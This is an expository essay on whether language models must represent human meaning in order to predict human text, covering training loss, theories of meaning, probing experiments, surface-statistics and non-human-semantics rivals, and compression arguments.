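# Whether a language model must represent human meaning in order to predict human text

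## The hypothesis and the terms it depends on

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one, given the text so far. Engineers train the network on an enormous body of human writing, gradually adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. Nobody supplies the meanings of the words, yet the finished models hold conversations and solve mathematical problems. Some researchers have concluded that a network cannot become very good at predicting human text without representing what the text means in much the way that people do. Others think that regularities among word forms are enough. Still others suspect that the networks represent meanings that differ from human ones.

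The hypothesis has no single founding text, and its supporters and critics often use "meaning", "represent" and "necessary" in different senses. Defining those words resolves much of the disagreement. The remaining question is largely empirical and hard to answer.

### What training rewards

Take the sentence "Nadia dropped the glass and it broke." Suppose a model has processed everything up to "it". It now spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary: say 0.5 on "shattered", 0.25 on "broke", a little on "bounced" and next to nothing on "sang" (the numbers are invented). The text continues with "broke". The model's loss at that point is its surprise, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual token. For a probability of 0.25 that comes to 2 bits. Had the model put 0.5 on "broke", the loss would have been 1 bit; at one in 1,024 it would have been 10.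 Over a text of N tokens the loss is the average:

L(m) = −(1/N) Σ log₂ m(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A lower loss means better prediction, but even the best possible predictor would have a loss above zero, because people can continue the same text in different ways. Someone who knew exactly how often people continue with "broke" and how often with "shattered" still wouldn't know which word would come next in a particular case.

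A model with only this training is called a base model. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the philosophical debates, describes it as a completion engine that continues text plausibly but cannot reliably follow instructions. Chat assistants are base models with further training on sample conversations and human ratings. The hypothesis is about base models because the further training could teach a model things that prediction alone did not.

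The training loss scores a model's prediction of the exact next word and doesn't directly measure meaning. If the next word is "broke", a model that preferred "shattered" is penalized, even though "shattered" would have fit nearly as well. Zheng and Shani (2026), in *Conceptizer*, treated this as a defect and changed the training so that all wordings of a target meaning share the reward, using a fixed list of about 9,000 concepts built from synonyms. In three model families, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, their method predicted unseen text better than three baselines at positions where one of these concepts came next. Ordinary training at these sizes therefore seems to miss some useful knowledge of meaning. Still, the penalty partly averages out in the long run, because a model does best when it predicts each wording as often as people use it. Knowing that two words mean nearly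 the same thing would help a model do this, but so would counting how often people use each one.

Inside the network, each token becomes a long list of numbers, and each layer revises the list using the surrounding tokens. By the last layers, the numbers at "it" may carry information from "glass". These numbers, or activations, are the model's representation of the text, though "representation" does not yet imply that the numbers are about anything.

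Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system built to predict tokens only predicts tokens. The inference mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Equally, anyone who thinks a low score requires meaning has to show why, because the formula above contains no term for meaning.

### Four things "meaning" can be

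The sentence about Nadia's glass shows how these four kinds of meaning differ. Reference is the relation between the words and the things they are about, here a particular woman and a particular glass now in pieces on a floor. Inferential role is what follows from the sentence, what it follows from and what it rules out. For example, if the sentence is true, the glass was whole a moment earlier and nobody can drink from it now. Similarity structure is the pattern of closeness among concepts, in which "glass" is closer to "cup" than to "kettle". Speaker meaning is what somebody intends to convey by using the words on a particular occasion. Someone who says the sentence to a barefoot child in the kitchen doorway means "stay out", while someone who says it to the owner of the glass may be apologizing.

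A model could have one of these kinds of meaning and lack another. For example, a model's table of word similarities could match people's almost perfectly, yet the model might continue "Nadia dropped the glass and it broke, so she poured her water into" with "it". It would then have the similarities between words right but not what follows from a glass breaking. Fixing the model so that it expects "another glass" would not connect it to the actual Nadia or let it know that the speaker was worried about the child's feet. A model might also refer to things without understanding what follows from statements about them. On some philosophical theories, a name refers because of the chain of past uses behind it, whatever its user believes. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that a model's words might inherit reference down such a chain, through the human text it learned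 from. That model could refer to Nadia even if its conclusions about her were hopeless.

"Human semantics" therefore needs a label each time it comes up. Evidence that a model's similarities match ours is evidence about similarities.

### Decodable, used, indispensable

According to Millière and Buckner, philosophers commonly place two conditions on saying that a model's activations represent meaning in the full sense. The activations must carry information about meaning, and the model must use that information.

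Their worked example is grammatical number. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should predict "are", although the nearest noun is singular. To check the first condition, a researcher trains a probe, a small model that classifies the language model's activations as "singular" or "plural". If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the information can be decoded from the activations. To check the second, the researcher removes only the information about number and tests whether the model then chooses the wrong verbs. When Lasri and colleagues did this in 2022, the model's agreement got worse. A real representation can be false, so a further check looks at the model's mistakes. When the model wrongly produces a plural verb, the researcher tests whether the probe's output is "plural" at that moment, and whether shifting the activations back to "singular" corrects the verb. If both are true,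 the model had represented the number incorrectly, rather than failing to represent it.

A model can fail to use information that a probe can decode from it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested models on a synthetic task in which the order of words in the prompt follows a hidden graph. The models had to predict the next word either immediately or after a short delay, inside a reply to an instruction. The test ran over 1,000 different assignments of words. Forming a representation of the graph did not guarantee that a model could use it to predict reliably, so a probe alone would have overstated how much of the information the models could use.

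Even if a model uses information about meaning to predict text, that information may not be necessary. An intervention on one network can show that this network relies on the information, but another network might reach the same loss without using it. Meaning is indispensable only if no such network is possible, which is a claim about a whole class of models.

### What "necessary" has to mean

Let C be a class of models, L(m) the loss of model m in bits per token, L\*(C) the lowest loss that any model in C can reach, and ε a margin in the same units. A property is necessary for C at margin ε if every model m in C with L(m) ≤ L\*(C) + ε has it. Finding many models with the property does not prove that it is necessary, because a single model in C within the margin that lacks it would be a counterexample.

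Whether a piece of knowledge counts as necessary depends heavily on the margin. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on knowing that a broken glass holds no water, and that a model without this knowledge incurs 3 extra bits of loss on each such token. Its average loss rises by 0.0003 bits. If the margin is 0.01 bits, the model is still within it, so the knowledge is not necessary at that margin. Much of what people understand may likewise affect the next word so rarely that lacking it adds little to the average loss. The class matters as much as the margin. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) explains that loss depends in an almost law-like way on the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computation spent, so the best attainable loss changes with the budget.

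Depending on the class, the claim comes in three strengths.

The strongest version of the hypothesis covers every possible predictor, of any size. It looks false, because an unimaginably large lookup table could list the right probability for every text without representing meaning.

A more serious version of the hypothesis covers predictors of limited size. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) compares the training task to a school exercise in which pupils fill in a missing word. A model with perfect memory could solve it by recall, but real models can memorise only a small fraction of their training text. They must therefore guess the missing words of sonnets and physics textbooks some other way, and Søgaard writes that "Such guessing requires semantics." The earlier steps are hard to dispute, but this last one needs an argument, because a model can also compress text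 by using word classes, stock phrases and habits of grammar. Søgaard himself says that a network unable to memorise text will have to compress it "somehow, e.g., by modeling it", which allows for other methods. His standard for semantics is also modest. By inferential semantics he means relations between stretches of text, and a model has it if it contains a broad map of concepts in which we can recognise some of the relations. Even a dictionary database such as WordNet can qualify, so his argument, if sound, still establishes less than meaning as people have it.

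The mildest version covers only the networks that training produces, with their architectures and their gradual, error-driven learning. It could be true even if a compact predictor without meaning is possible, provided training never finds one. This version is the easiest to test, and most of the evidence bears on it. It does not follow from the version about limited size, because the best network that training finds may predict much worse than the best possible network of that size. In that case, a proof about near-perfect predictors would not apply to the networks we have.

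### The hypothesis

With the blanks marked, it reads:

> If any base model of a stated class has a loss within a stated margin of the lowest that class can reach, then it represents the meaning of human text (in a stated sense of "meaning") much as people do, and it uses that representation to predict text.

The word "every" in the hypothesis comes from Søgaard's argument. The phrase "much as people" draws more on Piantadosi and Hill (2022), *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They argue that reference is not what fixes meaning, in reply to critics who hold that a system trained only on text can have no meanings because it never encounters the things words refer to. The critics' best-known illustration is an octopus that eavesdrops on human messages. Piantadosi and Hill point out that "justice" has meaning even though there is no object one could point to. They also note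 that we would recognise a postage stamp made of clear glass, or one that ants read by smell, even if we had never considered such a thing, because a stamp is roughly whatever one pays for and attaches to a letter to have it delivered. Their view, called conceptual role theory, is that a concept's meaning is its place among other concepts, and that reference is one optional part of that place.

Predicting text could reveal such places because human concepts produced the text. Piantadosi and Hill observe that one can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon because gravity produced them. They borrow a second analogy from dynamical systems, where one can sometimes recover the shape of a many-dimensional process from the record of a single changing quantity. Text might similarly be a limited record of thought that still contains enough information to recover some of it.

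Piantadosi and Hill argue that human-like meaning is possible in a language model and, given the behavioural and brain evidence they cite, likely, but they do not claim that it is necessary. They call the question empirical and hold that only the relations among a model's internal states can settle what it means, not its architecture, data or objective. They make this point against sceptics, but it applies equally to anyone who would infer meaning from the training objective alone. Millière and Buckner raise the different worry that Ned Block, whose version of conceptual role theory Piantadosi and Hill rely on, required the roles to connect sensory input with behaviour, and a text model has neither in any ordinary sense. It is also unclear whether correlations learned from text amount to inferential roles or only imitate them.

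### Surface statistics

The hypothesis and the first of its rivals both descend from the distributional hypothesis, usually summarized as the claim that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. Textbooks credit this claim to two linguists of the 1950s, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth, but neither held quite the view he is now cited for. Brunila and LaViolette, in *What company do words keep?*, reread the original works and found two distinct theories that diverge in many ways.

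In *Distributional Structure*, Harris (1954) defined the distribution of an element as the sum of all its environments, that is, the other elements it occurs with and their positions. He thought linguists could describe a language completely in these terms, without using meaning. For example, they should decide whether "persist" has one part or two by comparing it with "consist", "resist" and "pertain", without considering the word's meaning. He wrote that the structures of form and meaning are similar in various respects but not identical, and that they correlate most strongly in connected discourse, above all in mathematical proofs. He also distinguished whether a structure exists in the language from whether it exists in the speakers, two questions that people still confuse when discussing language models.

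Firth wrote "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", which *Back to Bacon*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, calls the implicit slogan of language-model research. Firth (1957), in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis*, treats meaning as a complex of relations to context, which for him includes the people, objects and events around the words as well as the words themselves. A training corpus contains the words but omits most of the rest of this context.

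If form and meaning usually run in parallel, a model could follow form and appear to follow meaning. Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, proposes this as an explicit rival, the Statistical Hypothesis, which holds that the models' meaningful-looking behaviour relies on the human ability to use language meaningfully but does not reproduce it. Her test for understanding is whether the meanings of a system's internal states explain its behaviour, which applies the use condition to the system's functioning as a whole.

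Nothing could refute the rival view if "surface statistics" included every computation over text. Any such computation is statistics in some sense, even one that tracks whether Nadia's glass is whole through a page of paraphrase. Here the term covers only regularities among word forms that a model can exploit without representing what the words mean. Titus likewise rejects the reply that sensitivity to such statistics simply is sensitivity to meaning.

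### Non-human semantics

A model might represent much more than word forms and still not form our concepts. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a system that searches medical records, weather, traffic and crime reports to find out why people in some community are dying younger. The system finds a real cause, but it cuts across "disease", "violence" and every other category we have, and our language has no word for it.

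This could be true even of a model that writes in English. A model that prints "Lucie is high risk" might not mean that Lucie is high risk, and its outputs might have contents that are neither true nor false, such as constraints on probabilities. Cappelen and Dever also distinguish what a system means from what makes it mean that. If human words get their meaning from speakers' intentions, and a model has no intentions, something else must give its outputs their meaning. The model could still share our concepts, even if it acquired them in an entirely different way.

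Their paper is exploratory. It argues for a possibility and contains no measurements of any model. Some machine-learning researchers expect the possibility to be real. The research post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, for example, discusses how people will learn about the "alien concepts" that models derive from trillions of tokens, and predicts that explanations in terms of familiar human concepts will succeed less and less.

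The three views lead one to expect different things.

| | Reword a text but keep its meaning | Change the internal state for one idea | Compare the model's categories with people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human semantics | Expectations about what happens next hardly move | Output changes as a person's would who had changed their mind on that point | Close match, closer as loss falls |
| Surface statistics | Expectations drift towards whatever usually follows the new words | Output changes along lines of wording, with no coherent effect on content | Match only where word use already mirrors meaning |
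| Non-human semantics | Expectations hardly move | Output changes coherently, over a set of cases that no human concept picks out | Partial match, perhaps looser as loss falls |

Stable predictions under rewording are evidence that a model doesn't rely on surface statistics, but they don't show whether its concepts are human. Telling human-like concepts from other kinds requires comparing the model with people and intervening on it precisely enough to show where a category begins and ends. Mixtures are also likely, since a network could use a human-like concept of glass and a nonhuman concept of something else.

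*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) reports that mainstream models have become much more accurate than people at predicting the next word, and attributes this partly to the models' better memory for both their training text and the words just before. Since people understand human meaning but predict less accurately, the models' advantage must come at least partly from something else. Representing human meaning could still be necessary for predicting human text without being sufficient, but a very low loss is weak evidence that a model represents the meanings of words as people do.

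## The meaning found in prompted outputs

The most accessible evidence about what a language model represents is the text it writes. Given the opening of a story, a good base model may add a thousand words in which the characters keep their names, broken glass stays broken, and the last scene resolves something raised in the first. Almost none of that was in the prompt. Each new sentence has to fit many earlier ones, and a system that tracked only which words tend to follow which should become incoherent within a paragraph. People who find this persuasive conclude that the model represents what the text is about.

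The argument depends on density of meaning, the number of mutually consistent relations a reader can interpret in a model's output, relative to its length. Suppose a model continues the sentence about Nadia's glass with "She swept up the pieces and drank from a mug." "She" refers to Nadia, "the pieces" depends on the glass having broken, and the mug makes sense because the glass is gone. The continuation has three relations in ten words, and at that rate a 300-word page would have about ninety.

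### Early samples

In June 2020 a writer who had spent the previous year generating poetry with GPT-2 got access to its successor, GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters. Without further training, GPT-3 produced parodies, puns, dialogues and verse in the manner of a poetry machine from a Stanisław Lem story. The writer got a simple summary of a passage without asking for one, by mentioning in the prompt a second-grader who wanted to know what the passage meant. The model continued with an explanation fit for a child.

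The most useful part of this record is a rough count of how many samples the writer had to read to find a good one. It was a few hundred with the smallest GPT-2, 50 to 100 with the largest, and three to five with GPT-3. These counts are one enthusiast's impressions, and the judge knew which model had written each sample. We would expect this trend under the hypothesis, since the larger models were also better predictors. But we would also expect it under the surface-statistics view, since a larger model also learns more about wording.

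GPT-3 also gave wrong answers to questions such as whether a toaster weighs more than a pencil, and a better prompt often corrected them. The writer concluded that sampling can prove that a model has some knowledge but can't prove that it lacks it. A wrong answer indeed doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge, but a correct answer proves that it has the knowledge only if nothing else could have produced that answer.

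In a later case, an OpenAI model called code-davinci-002 wrote almost all of a long essay on language as executable code, while a person chose among its continuations and occasionally edited them. Some readers reportedly found it among the most profound things they had ever read. Another complained that the paragraphs made less sense the longer one looked at them, and pointed to links that led nowhere and an invented quotation from the physicist Richard Feynman.

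### Model prose measured against human prose

More recent work uses counts instead of such impressions. *Large Language Models Preserve Semantic Isotopies in Story Continuations* (2025) comes closest to measuring coherence. An isotopy is a set of words in a text that share an element of meaning, as "deck", "sail" and "harbour" do. The researchers had five models continue stories, then calculated what fraction of each text's words belonged to an isotopy. The fractions differed between models but were broadly in line with those that people had found in human-written texts. The human benchmark was very small by comparison, and the measure is lenient, since a list of nautical words would score highly.

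*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports a less favorable result for models, based on four-word phrases. Given the first three words, the fourth varied less in model text than in human text. The models produced the phrase "one of the most" 2,787 times, against 870 in the large human corpus. The paper infers that, within a fixed word limit, a person would probably express more ideas than a model. This inference assumes that identical word sequences make identical claims and different sequences make different ones, which the paper acknowledges is coarse. "One of the most" can introduce almost any claim, and randomly ordered words can be more varied than a novel's phrasing without expressing more ideas.

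Studies disagree about whether model text is less varied than human text. Earlier studies summarized in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) found that model text is highly coherent but has a narrower vocabulary and fewer content words. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) found greater lexical diversity in model text, along with longer and rarer words and a higher predicted reading time per word. *LLM or Human?* (2026) compared research abstracts and found the human-written ones slightly more alike than the model-written ones. Genre may explain some of the disagreement. It is also possible that each text uses varied words while many texts share the same vocabulary.

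*The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) reports that a compression program shrinks model text more than human text, and that model text becomes more compressible as it gets longer while human text doesn't. Good prediction and good compression are closely linked, but this finding is ambiguous about meaning, because a text can compress well either by sticking to its subject or by repeating stock phrases.

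The argument requires a count of the relations between statements, and none of these measures provides one. Some of the flatness may also come from chat training rather than prediction.

### What ten fitting continuations rule out

Suppose a story has ten places where the text could continue in four ways, only one of which fits what has gone before. A system choosing blindly would get all ten right with probability

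(1/4)¹⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

or about one in a million. That rules out luck, provided the ten places are independent. If one early choice settles all the others, as when a text that has started on shipwrecks simply stays on shipwrecks, the chance is one in four.

Luck was never a plausible explanation, though. Evidence supports one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more probable under the first. If a system that understands the story as a person does gets each place right 99 percent of the time, it gets all ten right with probability 0.90. If a system that uses only regularities of wording gets each place right 90 percent of the time, it gets all ten right with probability 0.35. The result then favours understanding by a factor of about 2.6, far less than a million. A system that had memorised the story would get everything right, and a system with non-human categories might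 do as well as one with human categories.

A system may be able to predict much human text from wording alone. Durt, Froese and Fuchs argue that much of meaning is embedded in common patterns of language use, so a model can produce human-like text by modelling those patterns, without having any mental capacities. For example, the word "pieces" is easy to guess after "the glass broke" and "she swept up the".

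The example is much stronger evidence if common wording patterns predict the wrong continuation. "Nadia was still thirsty, so she filled the" normally leads to "glass", but not if the glass broke two paragraphs earlier. Where wording patterns predict no better than chance, ten correct continuations would be as strong evidence against surface statistics as against luck. Ordinary samples contain few such places, and casual readers don't count them.

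### Whether readers supply the meaning

Benzon (2023), in *The issue of meaning in large language models (LLMs)*, argues that texts contain no meaning, because meaning exists only in the heads of people who read them. He imagines replacing every word in the training text with a dot of its own colour. A network trained on the dots would end up with the same model as one trained on the words, because a network trained on words has only their forms to work with. Its output would be more dots, and a reader would find meaning there only after someone translated them back into words.

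One commenter replied with another thought experiment, in which people on another world who share no language with us receive everything ever written in English. The commenter thought that after long study they would work out most of how English works and many facts about our world, so the text must carry information about both. Benzon's position is closer to this than his slogan suggests. He separates the relations words have to one another from their connection to the world, and grants that models have the relations. Density of meaning counts those relations, so his thought experiment about dots is not an objection to it.

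If someone shuffled the dots before translating them back, the reader would get gibberish, despite having the same knowledge of English. The arrangement therefore comes from the model, even though the reader supplies the code.

However, readers do find meaning where there is none. *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues, 2023) reused statements that psychologists had written to sound deep while meaning nothing, such as "Consciousness is the growth of coherence, and of us." People had given them an average rating of 2.56 on a scale from 1 to 5, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. Thomas's *Mapping 'Profundity' in LLMs* reports that 81.7 percent of the participants had rated them at least somewhat profound. Most of the language models rated the statements higher than people had, with an average of 3.70. GPT-4's ratings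 fell to the human level only when its prompt included a few rated examples, so a model is a poor judge of whether another model's output means anything unless someone has calibrated it first.

It is less clear how much these ratings reveal about meaning itself, because a statement such as "Newborn babies require constant attention" can be meaningful without being profound. Thomas also looked inside a base model, Llama-3 8B, and found that a simple classifier could separate profound, pseudo-profound and mundane statements with 98 percent accuracy. However, the model's representations of these statements differed mainly in concreteness. The pseudo-profound statements also all came from one generator with 130 templates and 500 terms, so the classifier may have recognised only the generator's style.

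A reader's general impression of a long text is weak evidence that its parts fit together. *Writing That is Language Now?* (2025), a draft blog post, describes how its author spent part of 2020 annotating about 118 machine-written documents on cannabis legalization and an equal number by people, without knowing which were which. The author could find no point in some of GPT-2's sentences, even after rereading them many times. Five years later, two reviewers for the machine-learning conference ICLR gave 8 out of 10 to a machine-written paper that the post calls nonsense, and only one other reviewer flagged it. Unlike those GPT-2 sentences, the paper's sentences made sense individually, and the missing content showed only across the whole paper.

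### Whether people pick the best samples

People usually publish the samples they liked, and how much this matters depends on how they chose them. In the earlier example of ten places with four continuations each, if the generator chooses blindly, a person who reads only finished texts would have to read about a million to find one that fits throughout. A person who checks each continuation and asks for another whenever one fails would need about four tries per place, or forty in all. Selecting at each place could therefore supply all the coherence in the example.

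The method of selection matters greatly in the early cases. If the GPT-3 user read whole poems and kept one in five, selection explains a factor of five, which is trivial compared with a million. The curator of the essay on executable code selected branch by branch, and later said that the content was largely the curator's own, even though the model had written nearly all the words. The essay is therefore evidence about a person and a model working together. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the prompts beforehand and publishing every sample.

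### Whether novel text inherits its meaning

A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even though a photocopier understands nothing. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) ask whether a model's text could get its meaning second-hand too, even when the text is new.

They begin with a program that copies single words at random from human writing. If it happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they think each word has inherited a meaning but the sentence has none, because the words are in that order only by accident. A second program reads a sentence and swaps the name in it for another. They count its output "Plato was born in 1564" as meaningful, though false, because the program reliably preserves the structure that holds the words together. Grammar alone isn't enough to hold them together, as they show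 with the grammatical string "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." They propose that the string must also be intelligible, meaning that somebody could understand it in line with the conventions of English. Whether a model produces intelligible text or gibberish depends on which it was trained on. A model sensitive to intelligibility in this way can write new sentences that inherit their meaning from its training text.

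If Lederman and Mahowald are right, we cannot infer from a meaningful output that the model represents meaning. They explain why words in a sensible order mean what they do, but they assume that the model can find such an order and don't explain how. A model might do so by representing what follows from what, or through a very good command of wording.

They also raise a difficulty for their account. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who sat on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but by design no human text had used it that way, so there was no earlier reference to inherit. They consider whether the name could get its reference from the intentions of developers,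 human raters, users or readers, and find readers the most promising but still problematic. The alternative is interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if assuming so explains its behaviour well. On that view, the model itself could mean something by the name.

The result is relevant to the hypothesis because GPT-4 attached a consistent set of facts to a new name. It had no statistics about the name to draw on, but it could have used statistics about Robespierre by simply attaching familiar sentences about him to the new name. GPT-4 had also been trained on human feedback, and Lederman and Mahowald only conjecture that a model without that training would succeed.

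### Whether outputs need an intention behind them

Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, hold that words have a literal meaning on an occasion only if someone intends something by them, and that language models have no such intentions. To support the first claim, they describe a woman who mistakes a piece of sporting equipment stuck in a window for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and would naturally take her sentence to be true, but we judge that she said something false because she meant the animal. When a model prints the same sentence, no intention determines which kind of bat it is about.

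Hattangadi and Schoubye explain the appearance of meaning by a sort of pretence. If an ant crawling through sand happened to trace Sita's sentence, a passer-by would read it as English while knowing that the ant had asserted nothing. They call this ersatz meaning, and say that we read a chatbot's answers the same way and often learn true things by doing so.

An ant might spell out a sentence once by accident, but a model's answers about flying mammals consistently make sense under the interpretation that makes them relevant. Something in the model has to account for that reliability. The reply to Lederman and Mahowald attributes it to non-semantic proxies, which are statistical properties that accompany intelligibility. If a community's language had the syntax of English but wildly different meanings, and its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would plausibly learn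 the same weights and produce the same outputs.

That is a strong argument that text does not fix what its words refer to. It is a weaker argument about inferential role, because the two sets of texts have the same patterns of which sentences go with which, and a model could learn those patterns whatever the sentences are about. A model without intentions might also represent that broken glasses hold no water, and predict text better because of it, even if the sentences it prints assert nothing. Hattangadi and Schoubye would deny this as well, because they think the model's internal numbers carry no information about things in the world. Tests of the model's internals are better evidence about that claim than any of its outputs.

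### Inputs that no person would write

A token's embedding is its initial list of numbers, which defines a point in a space of many dimensions. Real tokens occupy only some of the points in that space. One experimenter picked random points that belong to no token and had sixteen base models complete the prompt "A typical definition of ___ would be", with one of these points in the blank.

The models mostly produced ordinary dictionary prose. Ten of the sixteen defined at least one non-word as "a person who is not a member of the Church of England." Small round objects, holes and the clergy also recurred in definitions from different developers' models. Some definitions were self-contradictory, such as "a thing that is not a thing". When the prompt contained only an empty pair of quotation marks, the base version of GPT-4 gave a similar definition, "a person who is not a member of the clergy".

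The experimenter speculated that the themes might be a private code by which the models organise their maps of the world, a form of non-human semantics. A commenter offered a more ordinary explanation. A model that always picks one of the most probable next words starts with a vague phrase like "a person who is not a member of the", and "Church" is one of the few likely continuations. If that is right, the themes should become much rarer when the model samples words in proportion to their probabilities. The commenter's explanation seems more likely, especially since the models probably learned from much of the same text.

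Either way, the experiment makes fluency weaker evidence. A reader can easily interpret these definitions, even though there was nothing to define. The definitions are also short and generic, so we can infer little from them about long texts whose parts constrain one another.

Researchers have also produced unreadable prompts from real tokens. They start with a readable prompt and use a program to search for another string that leads the model to give nearly the same probabilities to the text that follows. Some of the resulting strings look like gibberish to a person, so the model treats strings as equivalent that no reader would. This might mean that it responds to fragments of wording. Alternatively, the gibberish might put the model into the same internal state as the readable prompt, and that state could be quite human-like even though a person wouldn't reach it by reading the gibberish.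 Outputs alone can't show which explanation is right, so testing them again requires looking inside the model.

### How to measure density of meaning

*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) describes a partial measure of meaning. It estimates the number of ideas per word by counting a text's verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions, making some adjustments for common sequences, and dividing by the number of words. Without the adjustments, "Nadia dropped the glass and it broke" has two verbs and a conjunction in seven words, which gives 3/7, or 0.43. "Nadia dropped the Tuesday and it broke" also scores 0.43, because the measure estimates how many claims a text appears to make, regardless of whether they make sense together.

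Most of the available measures have a similar weakness.

| Measure | Nonsense that would score well |
|---|---|
| Ideas per word | Grammatical sentences with the nouns swapped |
| Variety of phrases | Words in random order |
| Share of words on a common theme | A list of words about ships |
| Readers' general impression | Solemn statements with no content |

A better procedure would have people count the relations directly. Raters who don't know where a text came from would break it into simple statements and mark each pair in which one statement explains, supports, refers back to or contradicts the other. The score would be the number of consistent links minus the number of contradictions, divided by the number of words. Raters would then do the same for a scrambled version of the text, with sentences shuffled and nouns swapped, to show how many links they find out of habit. In an invented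 example, a passage of 200 words has 60 consistent links and 4 contradictions, for a score of 0.28, and its scrambled version has 25 consistent links and 15 contradictions, for 0.05. The difference of 0.23 is what the arrangement contributes. The most important comparison would be with human continuations of the same prompts. The work is laborious but feasible, since *Writing That is Language Now?* marked coherence relations in more than 200 documents.

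A model could easily pass this test by reproducing memorised text. If a base model's training text is public, researchers can search it for long strings that match the output and discard the output passages that contain them. This search misses paraphrases, so the prompts should also set up situations with few precedents. For example, in a story where glass bounces and rubber shatters, the model has little to copy, and the usual continuation is wrong whenever a character drops something made of either material.

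## What accurate prediction requires a model to represent

Another way to test the hypothesis is to ask what the training objective requires. If a model could not mathematically reach a low loss without representing meaning, nobody would need to judge samples of its output. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the popular version of this idea in a 2023 interview, saying that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. The mathematics supports part of this. A perfect predictor must track certain differences between texts, but these are not always differences in meaning, and the guarantees weaken quickly for a predictor that is very good but not perfect.

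### The compression argument

Any model that predicts text can also compress it. With a suitable code, each token takes about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model assigned to it, so a better predictor produces a shorter file. The argument from compression to meaning starts from the fact that human text is full of regularities, because the people who wrote it know about objects, causes and one another. A model is far too small to store the text, so it can lower its loss only by finding regularities that cover many cases. Once it has learned the easy ones, such as spelling, the rest depend on what the text is about, so according to the argument, a model that keeps improving must eventually represent meaning.

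*The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern's essay on GPT-3, describes in detail what a model learns as its loss falls. Gwern measures the loss in bits per character rather than per token.

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| About 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, punctuation, plurals |
| Below 3 | Which words occur near each other |
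| About 2 | Some word order, so that sentences start to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | Pronouns and genres, so that a few sentences at a time sound human |
| About 0.7 | Whatever people know (Gwern's figure for human performance) |

Each step in a model's learning takes more training than the last and lowers the loss by less. One of Gwern's examples is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" loses 1 bit at that word, or 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Gwern estimates that calling someone dead ten sentences after describing them as alive adds less than 0.0001 bits per character. Gwern concludes that removing the little loss that remains takes knowledge of causes, physical objects and other people's schemes, and that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction."

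That conclusion is about ideal prediction. Gwern calls the argument logically impeccable but never found it convincing, because real models might need more text than exists, or might keep learning facts and surface patterns without getting beyond them. GPT-3's performance changed Gwern's mind, so the essay's case for real models depends on evidence from their outputs.

A model's bits per character also correspond only loosely to its skills. The essay quotes 1.46 bits per character for a model that only counted short strings of characters, and Claude Shannon's estimate of 0.6 to 1.3 bits for people guessing the next character. The counting model was therefore within 0.2 bits of the upper estimate for people, and well below the level at which sentences supposedly start to make sense.

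The blog post *Efficient parrots need "understanding"* treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, using a thought experiment by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Two boxes are connected by a wire, and the first has two buttons. Each button sends a string of 10,000 bits to the second box, where one button makes a red light flash and the other a green light. The strings differ every time, and scientists who trace the circuits find no pattern. The first box is sending English sentences that are true or false according to its database, padded with random bits, and the second translates them and checks them against its own database. If someone built a much smaller machine that predicted the lights, the post argues, the best explanation would be that it did something equivalent to reading the sentences. A small version of the model Llama 3 has 8 billion parameters and learned from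 15,000 billion tokens, so it too must use a more compact method than memorizing the text.

The comparison with Dennett's example is weaker than it looks. In his example, the form of a string gives almost no clue to whether the sentence is true, so a predictor has to use the content. Human text contains many clues to the next token that are easier to use than content. Llama was trained on nearly 2,000 tokens per parameter, which is too many to store, but, as with Søgaard's argument, this doesn't show which regularities the model uses instead. The post concedes that Llama might have found merely statistical factors. The argument therefore depends on how much of the prediction loss a model can remove only by representing meaning.

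### What one distinction is worth

Suppose a textbook prints the exercise "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because the ... is too large" and then gives the missing word. A model that splits its probability evenly between "trophy" and "suitcase" has a loss of 1 bit on the answer, while a model that gives "trophy" a probability of 0.95 has a loss of −log₂ 0.95, or about 0.07 bits. In ordinary prose, the noun comes before "too large", so the same knowledge of how objects fit helps the model choose between "large" and "small" after "because the trophy is too". With the same probabilities, the loss falls by 0.93 bits in either case. If one token in a thousand is like this, the average loss falls by about 0.0009 bits per token.

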